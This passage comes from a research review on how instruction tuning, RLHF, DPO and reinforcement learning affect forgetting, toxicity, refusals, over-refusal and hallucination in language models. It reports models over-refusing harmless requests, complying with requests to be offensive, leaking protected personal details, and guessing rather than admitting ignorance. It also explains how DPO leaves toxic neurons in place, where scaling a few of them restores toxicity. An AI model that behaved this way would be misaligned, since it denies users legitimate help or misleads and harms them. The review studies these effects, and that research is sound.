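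| Model and trained task | Gain, imitation | Drop, imitation | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

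Imitation taught instruction following better than GRPO did, but in every case it reduced performance on other tasks more. A lower learning rate reduced this forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more training. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main protection against forgetting.

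Chen and colleagues use a toy model to explain why reverse KL can forget less than forward KL even though it favours one kind of answer. In the model, old knowledge and the new task are two humps of a probability curve. A policy with one hump has to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reverse KL forgets slightly more than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1). If the policy has two humps, reverse KL can move one and leave the other largely intact, while forward KL loses 0.12 of the old one. A language model with many separate abilities is presumably more like the second case.

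They also tested rejection sampling. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused severe forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the failure of the one-off version. They prove that a model's correct answers form the closest distribution that solves the task, so imitating them should do little harm. Repeated training on a fixed sample may move the model past that distribution by making those particular answers too likely. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. The benefit of fresh answers is therefore better established than the reason for it.

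Both studies began with finished assistants and taught them one narrow skill. Instruction tuning is meant to change a base model's behaviour broadly, so the results are most relevant after that stage, when developers choose between adding more demonstrations and letting the model learn from its own answers.

### Generalisation and variety under RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after each stage of the pipeline. Models trained with RLHF handled new inputs better than those with instruction tuning alone, especially when the inputs differed more from the training data, but their outputs were considerably less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, likewise describes models that generalise well to new prompts but concentrate their probability on a few likely answers. It adds that they may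 lose calibration, meaning their probabilities no longer match how often they are right.

The RLHF objective explains part of this loss. With a small $\beta$, the best policy turns modest differences in score into huge differences in probability. In the example with three responses, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 would give the highest-scoring one more than 99.9% of the probability. Two responses with equal scores would keep their original proportions, but a learned reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score, so RLHF can eliminate variety over differences that no person would care about.

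Verifiable rewards avoid that problem because all correct answers score the same. Researchers still report a loss of variety with these rewards, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is about this loss.

Dividing by probability, which turns a policy gradient into imitation, also changes how much each question influences training. REINFORCE gives more weight to questions the model often answers correctly, while MaxRL divides by the success rate, which gives difficult questions more weight. When Song and colleagues compared the two on the same mixture of mathematics data, the model trained with REINFORCE was more often right on a single attempt, but the one trained with MaxRL solved more problems at least once in several attempts.

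## Do the preference stages make models less toxic?

Preference training can only teach what the comparisons contain, so it should make a model less toxic if raters often see abusive answers and rank them lower. In InstructGPT, toxicity fell slightly, and nearly all of the drop came from instruction tuning. The preference stages mainly made the model more likely to follow instructions, including instructions to be offensive. Training on comparisons chosen specifically to reduce toxicity works much better, although the model keeps the internal features that produce toxic text.

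### How comparisons should reduce toxicity

If raters pick polite replies over abusive ones, the reward model learns to score abuse lower, and reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Under the formulas for the classic pipeline, if raters prefer the polite reply in 90% of such pairs, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\log 9$, about 2.2. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy divides the odds of abuse by nine, so a model that was abusive half the time would be abusive 10% of the time. If raters are evenly split, the difference in reward is zero and training doesn't change the odds of abuse.

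InstructGPT's data probably weakened this mechanism. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something harmful. They told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Abusive answers also seem to have been rare. In those evaluations, contractors flagged violent content or insults to protected groups so rarely on customers' prompts that the researchers found no significant differences between models. The training comparisons came from similar prompts, so raters can't have seen many abusive replies.

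### InstructGPT's toxicity at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues had each model complete 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the Perspective scores. They sampled evenly across the range of prompt toxicity, so the averages are higher than they would be for a typical sample. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models.

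| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, the SFT model was slightly less toxic than GPT-3, but InstructGPT was not. With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT scored 0.037 below GPT-3, and the SFT model had already achieved 0.034 of that. Across all three model sizes, the models trained with PPO scored anywhere from 0.020 below to 0.008 above the SFT model on the respectful test. The preference stages therefore brought no consistent benefit. (PPO started from a slightly different SFT model, so these differences are approximate.)

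According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. That figure is for the whole pipeline, and the averages suggest that most of the reduction comes from the demonstrations.

The demonstrations may deserve less credit than the scores suggest, though. Contractors also rated completions of 1,729 prompts. They rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they also rated its continuations the least plausible and ranked them lowest overall. They had been told to rank plausible continuations mainly by toxicity, so the SFT model would have ranked well if its text had been plausible. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses, and very short responses have less room for toxic content.

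### Toxic on request

The clearest effect of the preference stages was a wider gap in toxicity between the respectful and offensive instructions. The choice of instruction changed toxicity by 0.052 for GPT-3, 0.057 for the SFT model, and 0.204 for InstructGPT.

GPT-3 treats an instruction as more text to continue, so asking for offensive language has only a modest effect. Raters trained InstructGPT to do what the prompt asks, and this carries over to requests for abuse. The model also has to be capable enough to comply. Under the offensive instruction, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.263, not far above its SFT counterpart's 0.236, while the six-billion-parameter version scored 0.512 against 0.250.

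Whether this counts as a failure depends on the use. Ouyang and colleagues point out that toxic text from a public chatbot could do harm, but the same text could help someone train a better toxicity detector. They acknowledge that InstructGPT readily follows harmful instructions because they prioritized helpfulness in the training data.

### When the preferred answers are toxic too

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran the whole pipeline on public data and tested the models after each stage. They used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The data were about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which each conversation comes with a chosen and a rejected reply. They tuned each base model to imitate the chosen replies, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the tuned model.

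The table shows how the finished models differed from the base models on five measures. The percentages are relative changes, averaged over the four models and both algorithms.

| Measure | Test | Overall change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete a sentence five times; the highest score counts | Negligible | Slight rise with instruction tuning, then a fall with PPO or DPO |
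| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% | Instruction tuning |
| Ethics | Recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Misses down 31% | Instruction tuning, then further gains from PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Pick the right answer to TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy down 25% | Instruction tuning |
| Privacy | Keep a personal detail secret, in 1,800 prompts | Leaks up 12% | PPO or DPO |

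Only ethics clearly improved. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons of helpfulness makes a model more likely to agree with users and comply with their latest request, even if that request is for a phone number they had just asked it to protect. This can explain only part of the rise in agreement with stereotypes, because most of it came before training on comparisons began.

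The toxicity result has a simpler explanation. Perspective rated 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic. Instruction tuning copies the chosen replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then push toxicity back down because the rejected reply is usually the more toxic of the two. But the contrast is weak, since at most 14.3% of pairs can contain a toxic reply and the rest provide little information about toxicity. Toxicity followed the same pattern with toxic and harmless prompts, and with a system message that encouraged rude language.

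To trace the other changes to particular examples, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. For PPO, they applied the method to a reward model. Most of the examples they expected to be harmful received scores indicating harm, so the method could help developers find and remove such examples. However, it relies on several approximations, and they did not retrain any models without the suspect data.

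Instruction tuning lowered toxicity in InstructGPT but slightly raised it here, probably because the data differ. InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers with possible harm in mind, whereas a chosen reply in Anthropic's data only had to be better than one alternative. The two largest models also trained at a learning rate 500 times lower than OLMo 2's in instruction tuning, so stronger training might have had larger effects.

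### Harmlessness as a separate goal

Preference training reduces toxicity much more when the pairs differ mainly in toxicity. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the base version of Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A toxicity classifier picked the least toxic reply as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. Tuning the model to imitate toxic comments instead raised the share from 22% to 38%. They measured these shares on only 100 prompts and trained each model once, but the differences are large.

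This experiment skipped instruction tuning, so a preference stage can reduce toxicity without it. The experiment also used a classifier instead of human raters. This avoids the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it rewards any reply that the classifier labels non-toxic.

Anthropic addressed that conflict in 2022 by collecting two kinds of comparison for the dataset that Li and colleagues later used. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful reply, which became the rejected one. Collecting the two sets separately ensures that raters see harmful replies, but a single reward model trained on both still combines the two goals into one score.

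Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, based on a short list of written principles. It has two phases:

1. The model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers in light of a principle and rewrites them. Developers then tune the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which one fits a principle better. Those judgements, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, train the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

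The first stage is instruction tuning on demonstrations the model wrote itself, so both stages train the model to be harmless. Anthropic also wanted the model to explain its objections, because its earlier harmless models often avoided sensitive questions altogether.

Safe RLHF, which Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe in their review of earlier work, keeps the two goals apart during optimisation as well. It balances a reward $r$ for helpfulness against a cost $c$ for harm, using a Lagrange multiplier. In simplified form, the policy maximises

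$$\mathbb{E}\big[ r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y) \big],$$

and training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above a chosen limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Developers therefore set how much harm they will accept, and the exchange rate between help and harm adjusts to meet it. With an ordinary reward model, the exchange rate depends on whatever trade-offs the raters happened to make.

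### Safety scores by stage in open models

Developers now usually measure whether a model helps with harmful requests rather than whether its language is toxic. The two measures can give opposite results, because polite instructions for making a weapon would get a low toxicity score. The newer tests still allow the same comparison between stages.

For the 405-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, the average score on six safety tests (higher is better) was 87.7 after instruction tuning, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Neither later stage improved on the instruction-tuned model's score.

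*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer family of open models that includes Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and Think, which reasons at length before answering. Latif and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave substantive help. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Version and test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
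|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

Instruction tuning produced most of the reduction in the unsafe rate in every row. DPO then raised the rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. After the later stages, only one of the four rates was lower than it had been after instruction tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also reports that refusals declined during DPO.

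A shortage of safety examples does not obviously explain the rise. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces Olmo 3's data mix, one safety dataset supplied 10,957 of 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples and 2,203 of 150,000 preference pairs, so its share was about three times as large in the preference data. Perhaps the other pairs mostly reward fuller and more helpful answers, which also makes the model somewhat more helpful with harmful requests.

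DPO can also fail to produce refusals even when the refusal is the preferred answer in every training pair. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In one, DPO separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly on the training pairs, yet the model refused none of 16 new requests. The training measure compares two given texts, but what the model writes depends on which words it is likely to begin with. A refusal that starts out very unlikely can become much more likely and still almost never appear. The developers then turned to instruction tuning on safety examples, which raises a refusal's probability directly.

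Unsafe rates on single requests may nonetheless miss a benefit of the later stages. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3.1 32B on prompts that included 32 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Adding examples of compliance with harmless requests made the instruction-tuned version more likely to answer a harmful request, but had little effect on the versions after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Preference training seems to have helped this model separate cooperativeness from willingness to do harm.

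Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without any demonstrations, and found mixed effects. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%, compared with 10.3% after training on precise instructions, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. Further training on verifiable rewards appears to do little damage to a model that is already safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found almost no change in harmfulness after such training, but a significant increase after further instruction tuning, much as models forget other skills.

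### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so developers also test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. These tests often use questions that sound dangerous but are not.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) filled the same sentence templates with different words to make matching harmful and harmless requests. The table shows results for finished open models, averaged over translations of each request into dozens of languages.

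| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Apertus-8B, earlier version | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The newer of the two Apertus models is safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is the usual trade-off. Qwen3.5 did well on both measures, so the trade-off is avoidable. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because safety experts who reviewed a sample of the supposedly harmless requests agreed that only 65% were harmless. Olmo answered none of the harmful requests in their original English, so English tests like those of Latif and colleagues can miss many failures.

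These figures don't show which training stage caused the refusals. Instruction tuning and preference training can both cause them. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding safety demonstrations to instruction tuning made LLaMA models refuse too much. By contrast, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied standard DPO to three models of eight or nine billion parameters and found that they refused only 0.0% to 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal. The choice of examples probably matters more than the training method. If the data pair alarming words with refusals and never with helpful answers, either method can teach the model to refuse harmless requests that contain those words.

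### What DPO changes inside the network

If preference training makes a model write less toxic text, the model may have lost the ability to write it or may still have that ability but not use it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in GPT-2 medium, a model small enough to examine neuron by neuron.

As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, $x$, that represents the text so far. Part of each layer is a set of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds when active. Together the neurons add

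$$\sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction. Many of these values promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the model's last layer reduced average toxicity on especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that such values contribute to toxic output.

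Lee and colleagues next applied DPO to pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' keys and values hardly changed. Small changes across earlier layers shifted $x$ so that it activated those neurons less. They conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them.

They then reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which returned toxicity to 0.458. For example, if DPO reduced $k_i \cdot x$ from 2 to 0.2, multiplying the key by ten restores it to 2, so the neuron is as active as before.

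Later work confirmed that the change is spread out but found that toxic neurons explain little of it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models of up to eight billion parameters. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activity and measured how far toxicity fell. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

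The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in ways that reduced toxicity and the others in ways that increased it, leaving a net reduction. Some of the helpful neurons promoted the opposite of toxic language, and DPO made them more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the helpful neurons, they roughly matched DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. These results support Lee and colleagues' account of the bypass better than their focus on a few neurons.

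Toxicity also remains detectable inside the model after DPO. Wehner and Fritz trained new classifiers on the internal activity of their detoxified model. Given one toxic and one non-toxic reply, the classifiers scored the toxic one higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes fixing this by training the model until its internal activity no longer distinguishes toxic continuations from harmless ones.

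A bypass helps explain why safety training can be easy to undo, and why a normally polite model can still be abusive on request. But bypasses may not be unique to preference training. Lee and colleagues cite a study of ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks, in which the model learned only a thin "wrapper" in its last layers. They suspect that DPO's changes are more spread out because its KL penalty discourages large changes anywhere.

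## Do the preference stages make models more truthful?

Raters usually find it harder to spot a false reply than an abusive one, and nobody can tell from a correct reply whether the model had learned the fact or guessed it. In InstructGPT, the preference stages raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA far more than instruction tuning did. However, on tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT invented facts about twice as often as the instruction-tuned model. Both results depend on what training rewards, especially whether it penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance.

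### Why imitation might teach guessing

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also worked on InstructGPT, made the best-known argument for using reinforcement learning to make models truthful. He presented it at Berkeley in April 2023, in a talk available as UC Berkeley's *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Schulman compared a language model to a store of linked facts from its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to turn those facts into answers.

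Suppose one demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the pretraining text contained that fact, the model learns to report something it has stored. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, training pushes the model to produce a title it has not stored. The demonstration is correct, but it encourages the model to make up answers. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

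The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same problem. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the trained model may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, because the stronger model lacked the answer.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text, where the facts are in the prompt, or to writing a story. The harm also comes only if the model generalises from such examples to a habit of guessing, rather than simply memorising that the film is called "Solo". Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but he gives no proof, and experiments are needed to show whether models generalise this way.

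Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the policy writes the answers. If it makes up film titles, most will be wrong and score badly, while most of its answers to questions whose facts it has stored will score well. The policy can therefore learn when to answer without anyone measuring its knowledge. Goldberg counts any training that scores the model's own answers as reinforcement learning, whatever the algorithm.

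A reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never produces it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of that answer. Schulman similarly describes imitation as showing the model how to express uncertainty or question a false premise, and reinforcement learning as teaching it when to do so.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

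$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-4) = 5p - 4.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8, so the model should answer when it is more than 80% confident and otherwise abstain. The table compares this scheme with one that scores a wrong answer as 0, as most exams do.

| Chance of being right | Average score if wrong answers earn 0 | Average score if wrong answers lose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −3.0 |
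| 60% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When wrong answers cost nothing, guessing beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. More generally, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where each $r$ is the reward for that kind of response. The rule helps only if the model has some internal sign of how likely it is to be right. Schulman thinks that models do have one, at least for simple questions.

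In RLHF, the reward model learns these three rewards from comparisons, so they depend on how often raters notice errors. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time because many wrong answers look fine. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps in reward are then $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and the threshold is $0.41 / (0.41 + 2.20)$, or about 16%. A policy trained on this reward should guess most of the time. If raters caught enough errors to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 98% of the time, the threshold would be 64%.

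According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct it was. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and they end up approving what is convincing and "what sounds right". Long answers make this worse because most mix true and false statements. His extreme example was 100 lines of code with one error.

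### What new facts do to a model

Researchers can test the claim that imitation teaches guessing by controlling how many of the demonstrated facts are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company.

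They first worked out what the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers to each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. For 24%, the model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts.

The researchers then tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had caused almost no loss of accuracy, and removing them from the data made little difference. They lowered accuracy as training continued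 to 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example.

A simple formula fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U.$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the fractions of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. If half the dataset is known and half is unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned only the known half. The prediction falls to 36.4% when the model has learned the unknown half as well, which is slightly below the prediction for a model that has learned none of the examples.

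Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it already knew. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. It even got worse at kinds of question that were missing from the training data. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are located made it worse at saying who founded a company. This fits Schulman's account, in which the model learns a general habit of answering without a stored fact.

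The errors have at least one other possible explanation, though. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the name of a county may produce that name where it doesn't belong. Such errors would be a side effect of memorising rather than a habit of guessing, but both may contribute.

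Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, and they note that the results may not carry over to long ones. Their finding about stopping early is still relevant to InstructGPT, whose final SFT model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the model that PPO started from was trained for two. If extra passes teach guessing, the SFT baseline was more exposed to the problem than the PPO policy. However, the data in the two studies are too different to estimate the size of that effect.

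The choice of known facts also affected accuracy. It was 40.5% after tuning only on facts the model always got right, and 43.6% after tuning on facts it got right with some prompts but not others. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning teaches more than style, because the examples affect how well a model uses facts it already has.

### Abstaining by imitation

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half of a dataset with "I don't know". The table gives the results at the best stopping point, with average scores under the two schemes above.

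| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if wrong answers earn 0 | Score if wrong answers lose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 0.43 | −1.85 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 0.36 | −0.53 |

Relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half and lost few right ones. When the model answered, it was right 61.8% of the time. Its accuracy was the same after 50 passes, so relabelling also seems to have prevented the late decline. The model still answered too readily for a penalty of 4, under which it would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

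So instruction tuning can teach a model when to abstain, without any reward, if the developer finds out what the model knows. The developer could imitate the 80% threshold by relabelling every question that the model gets right less than 80% of the time. This weakens the claim that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning. Truthfulness requires training data that depends on the particular model's knowledge, and reinforcement learning is one way to get it. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions, and the labels would be wrong for a different model.

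According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta already chose demonstrations with the model's knowledge in mind when it tuned Llama 3. They also cite a 2024 experiment that compared two sets of training answers, one written by the pretrained model alone and the other with the help of retrieved documents. Tuning on the document-based answers made the model less factual, probably because the documents contained facts that were new to it. Developers who look things up to improve the demonstrations may therefore make the model's own answers worse.

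### Guessing before and after tuning

Imitating demonstrations can teach a model to guess, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining already produces guessing, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is deciding whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in this task come from the training text and half are random errors. A base model can do the task by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it misclassifies a share $m$ of the statements, the share of errors in its own writing is at least

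$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For someone's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the second term is tiny. If the training text never gives the date, the model can do little better than toss a coin, $m$ is near one half, and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

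A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound doesn't rule this out, because such a model no longer matches its training text and so has a large $\delta$. Pretraining therefore discourages abstaining, and some later stage has to introduce it. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers expect a base model's error rate to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text.

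Kalai and colleagues then explain why guessing survives the later stages. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know. Under that scheme, the one of Gekhman and colleagues' two models that never abstained scores 0.43, and the one that sometimes did scores 0.36. Developers who select models by benchmark scores will tend to choose the first.

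In one example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored. The same reasoning applies to training. A verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for admitting ignorance. Schulman's argument shows that a different reward could.

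They do credit RLHF and DPO with reducing one kind of hallucination, the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which TruthfulQA measures. A model that repeats a superstition has often seen the truth as well, unlike a model that makes up a birthday it never saw. A reward can therefore help by making the true answer more likely than the popular one, without requiring the model to abstain.

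### InstructGPT on TruthfulQA

Ouyang and colleagues' results fit this second kind of improvement. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models did on TruthfulQA when each question followed six example questions with answers. Models trained as graders scored the responses.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.284 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
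| True and informative | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| True but uninformative | 0.033 | 0.244 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

The preference stages raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 42 percentage points, while instruction tuning raised it by only two. Instruction tuning did account for about half of the increase in true answers from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, but nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative. It had replaced many of GPT-3's false answers with evasions, which the preference stages nearly eliminated.

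This is not what one would expect from Schulman's argument. If the reward had mainly taught the model to abstain when unsure, uninformative answers should have become more common.

The pattern depends on size. The next table shows the share of true and informative answers with the same prompt.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.193 | 0.267 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
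| 6 billion | 0.186 | 0.253 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| 175 billion | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.689 |

Plain PPO improved truthfulness at every model size, but the version with pretraining text mixed in lost much of that gain in the smaller models. Perhaps the web text reintroduced some of the web's misconceptions. If so, the same mix that repaired InstructGPT's reading comprehension also made it less truthful than plain PPO would have.

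The automatic grades also overstate the improvement. When people graded the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found only "small but significant" gains over GPT-3, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In their acknowledgements, they thank Evans and Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains from PPO. OpenAI's announcement gives scores of 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 for the SFT model and 0.413 for InstructGPT. As with the automatic grades, the gain appears after instruction tuning, but InstructGPT's score is well below 0.689. InstructGPT's advantage shrank by only a couple of points when the researchers left out questions chosen to trip up GPT-3, so those questions don't account for all of the gains.

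### Asking the models to hold back

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the test with an added instruction to beware of common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This comes close to testing whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The table keeps the six example questions, counts true but uninformative answers as abstentions, and uses the scoring scheme that deducts 4 points for a wrong answer.

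| 175-billion-parameter model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% | −2.61 | −2.01 |
| SFT model | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% | −1.67 | −0.39 |
| PPO | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% | −0.23 | 0.36 |
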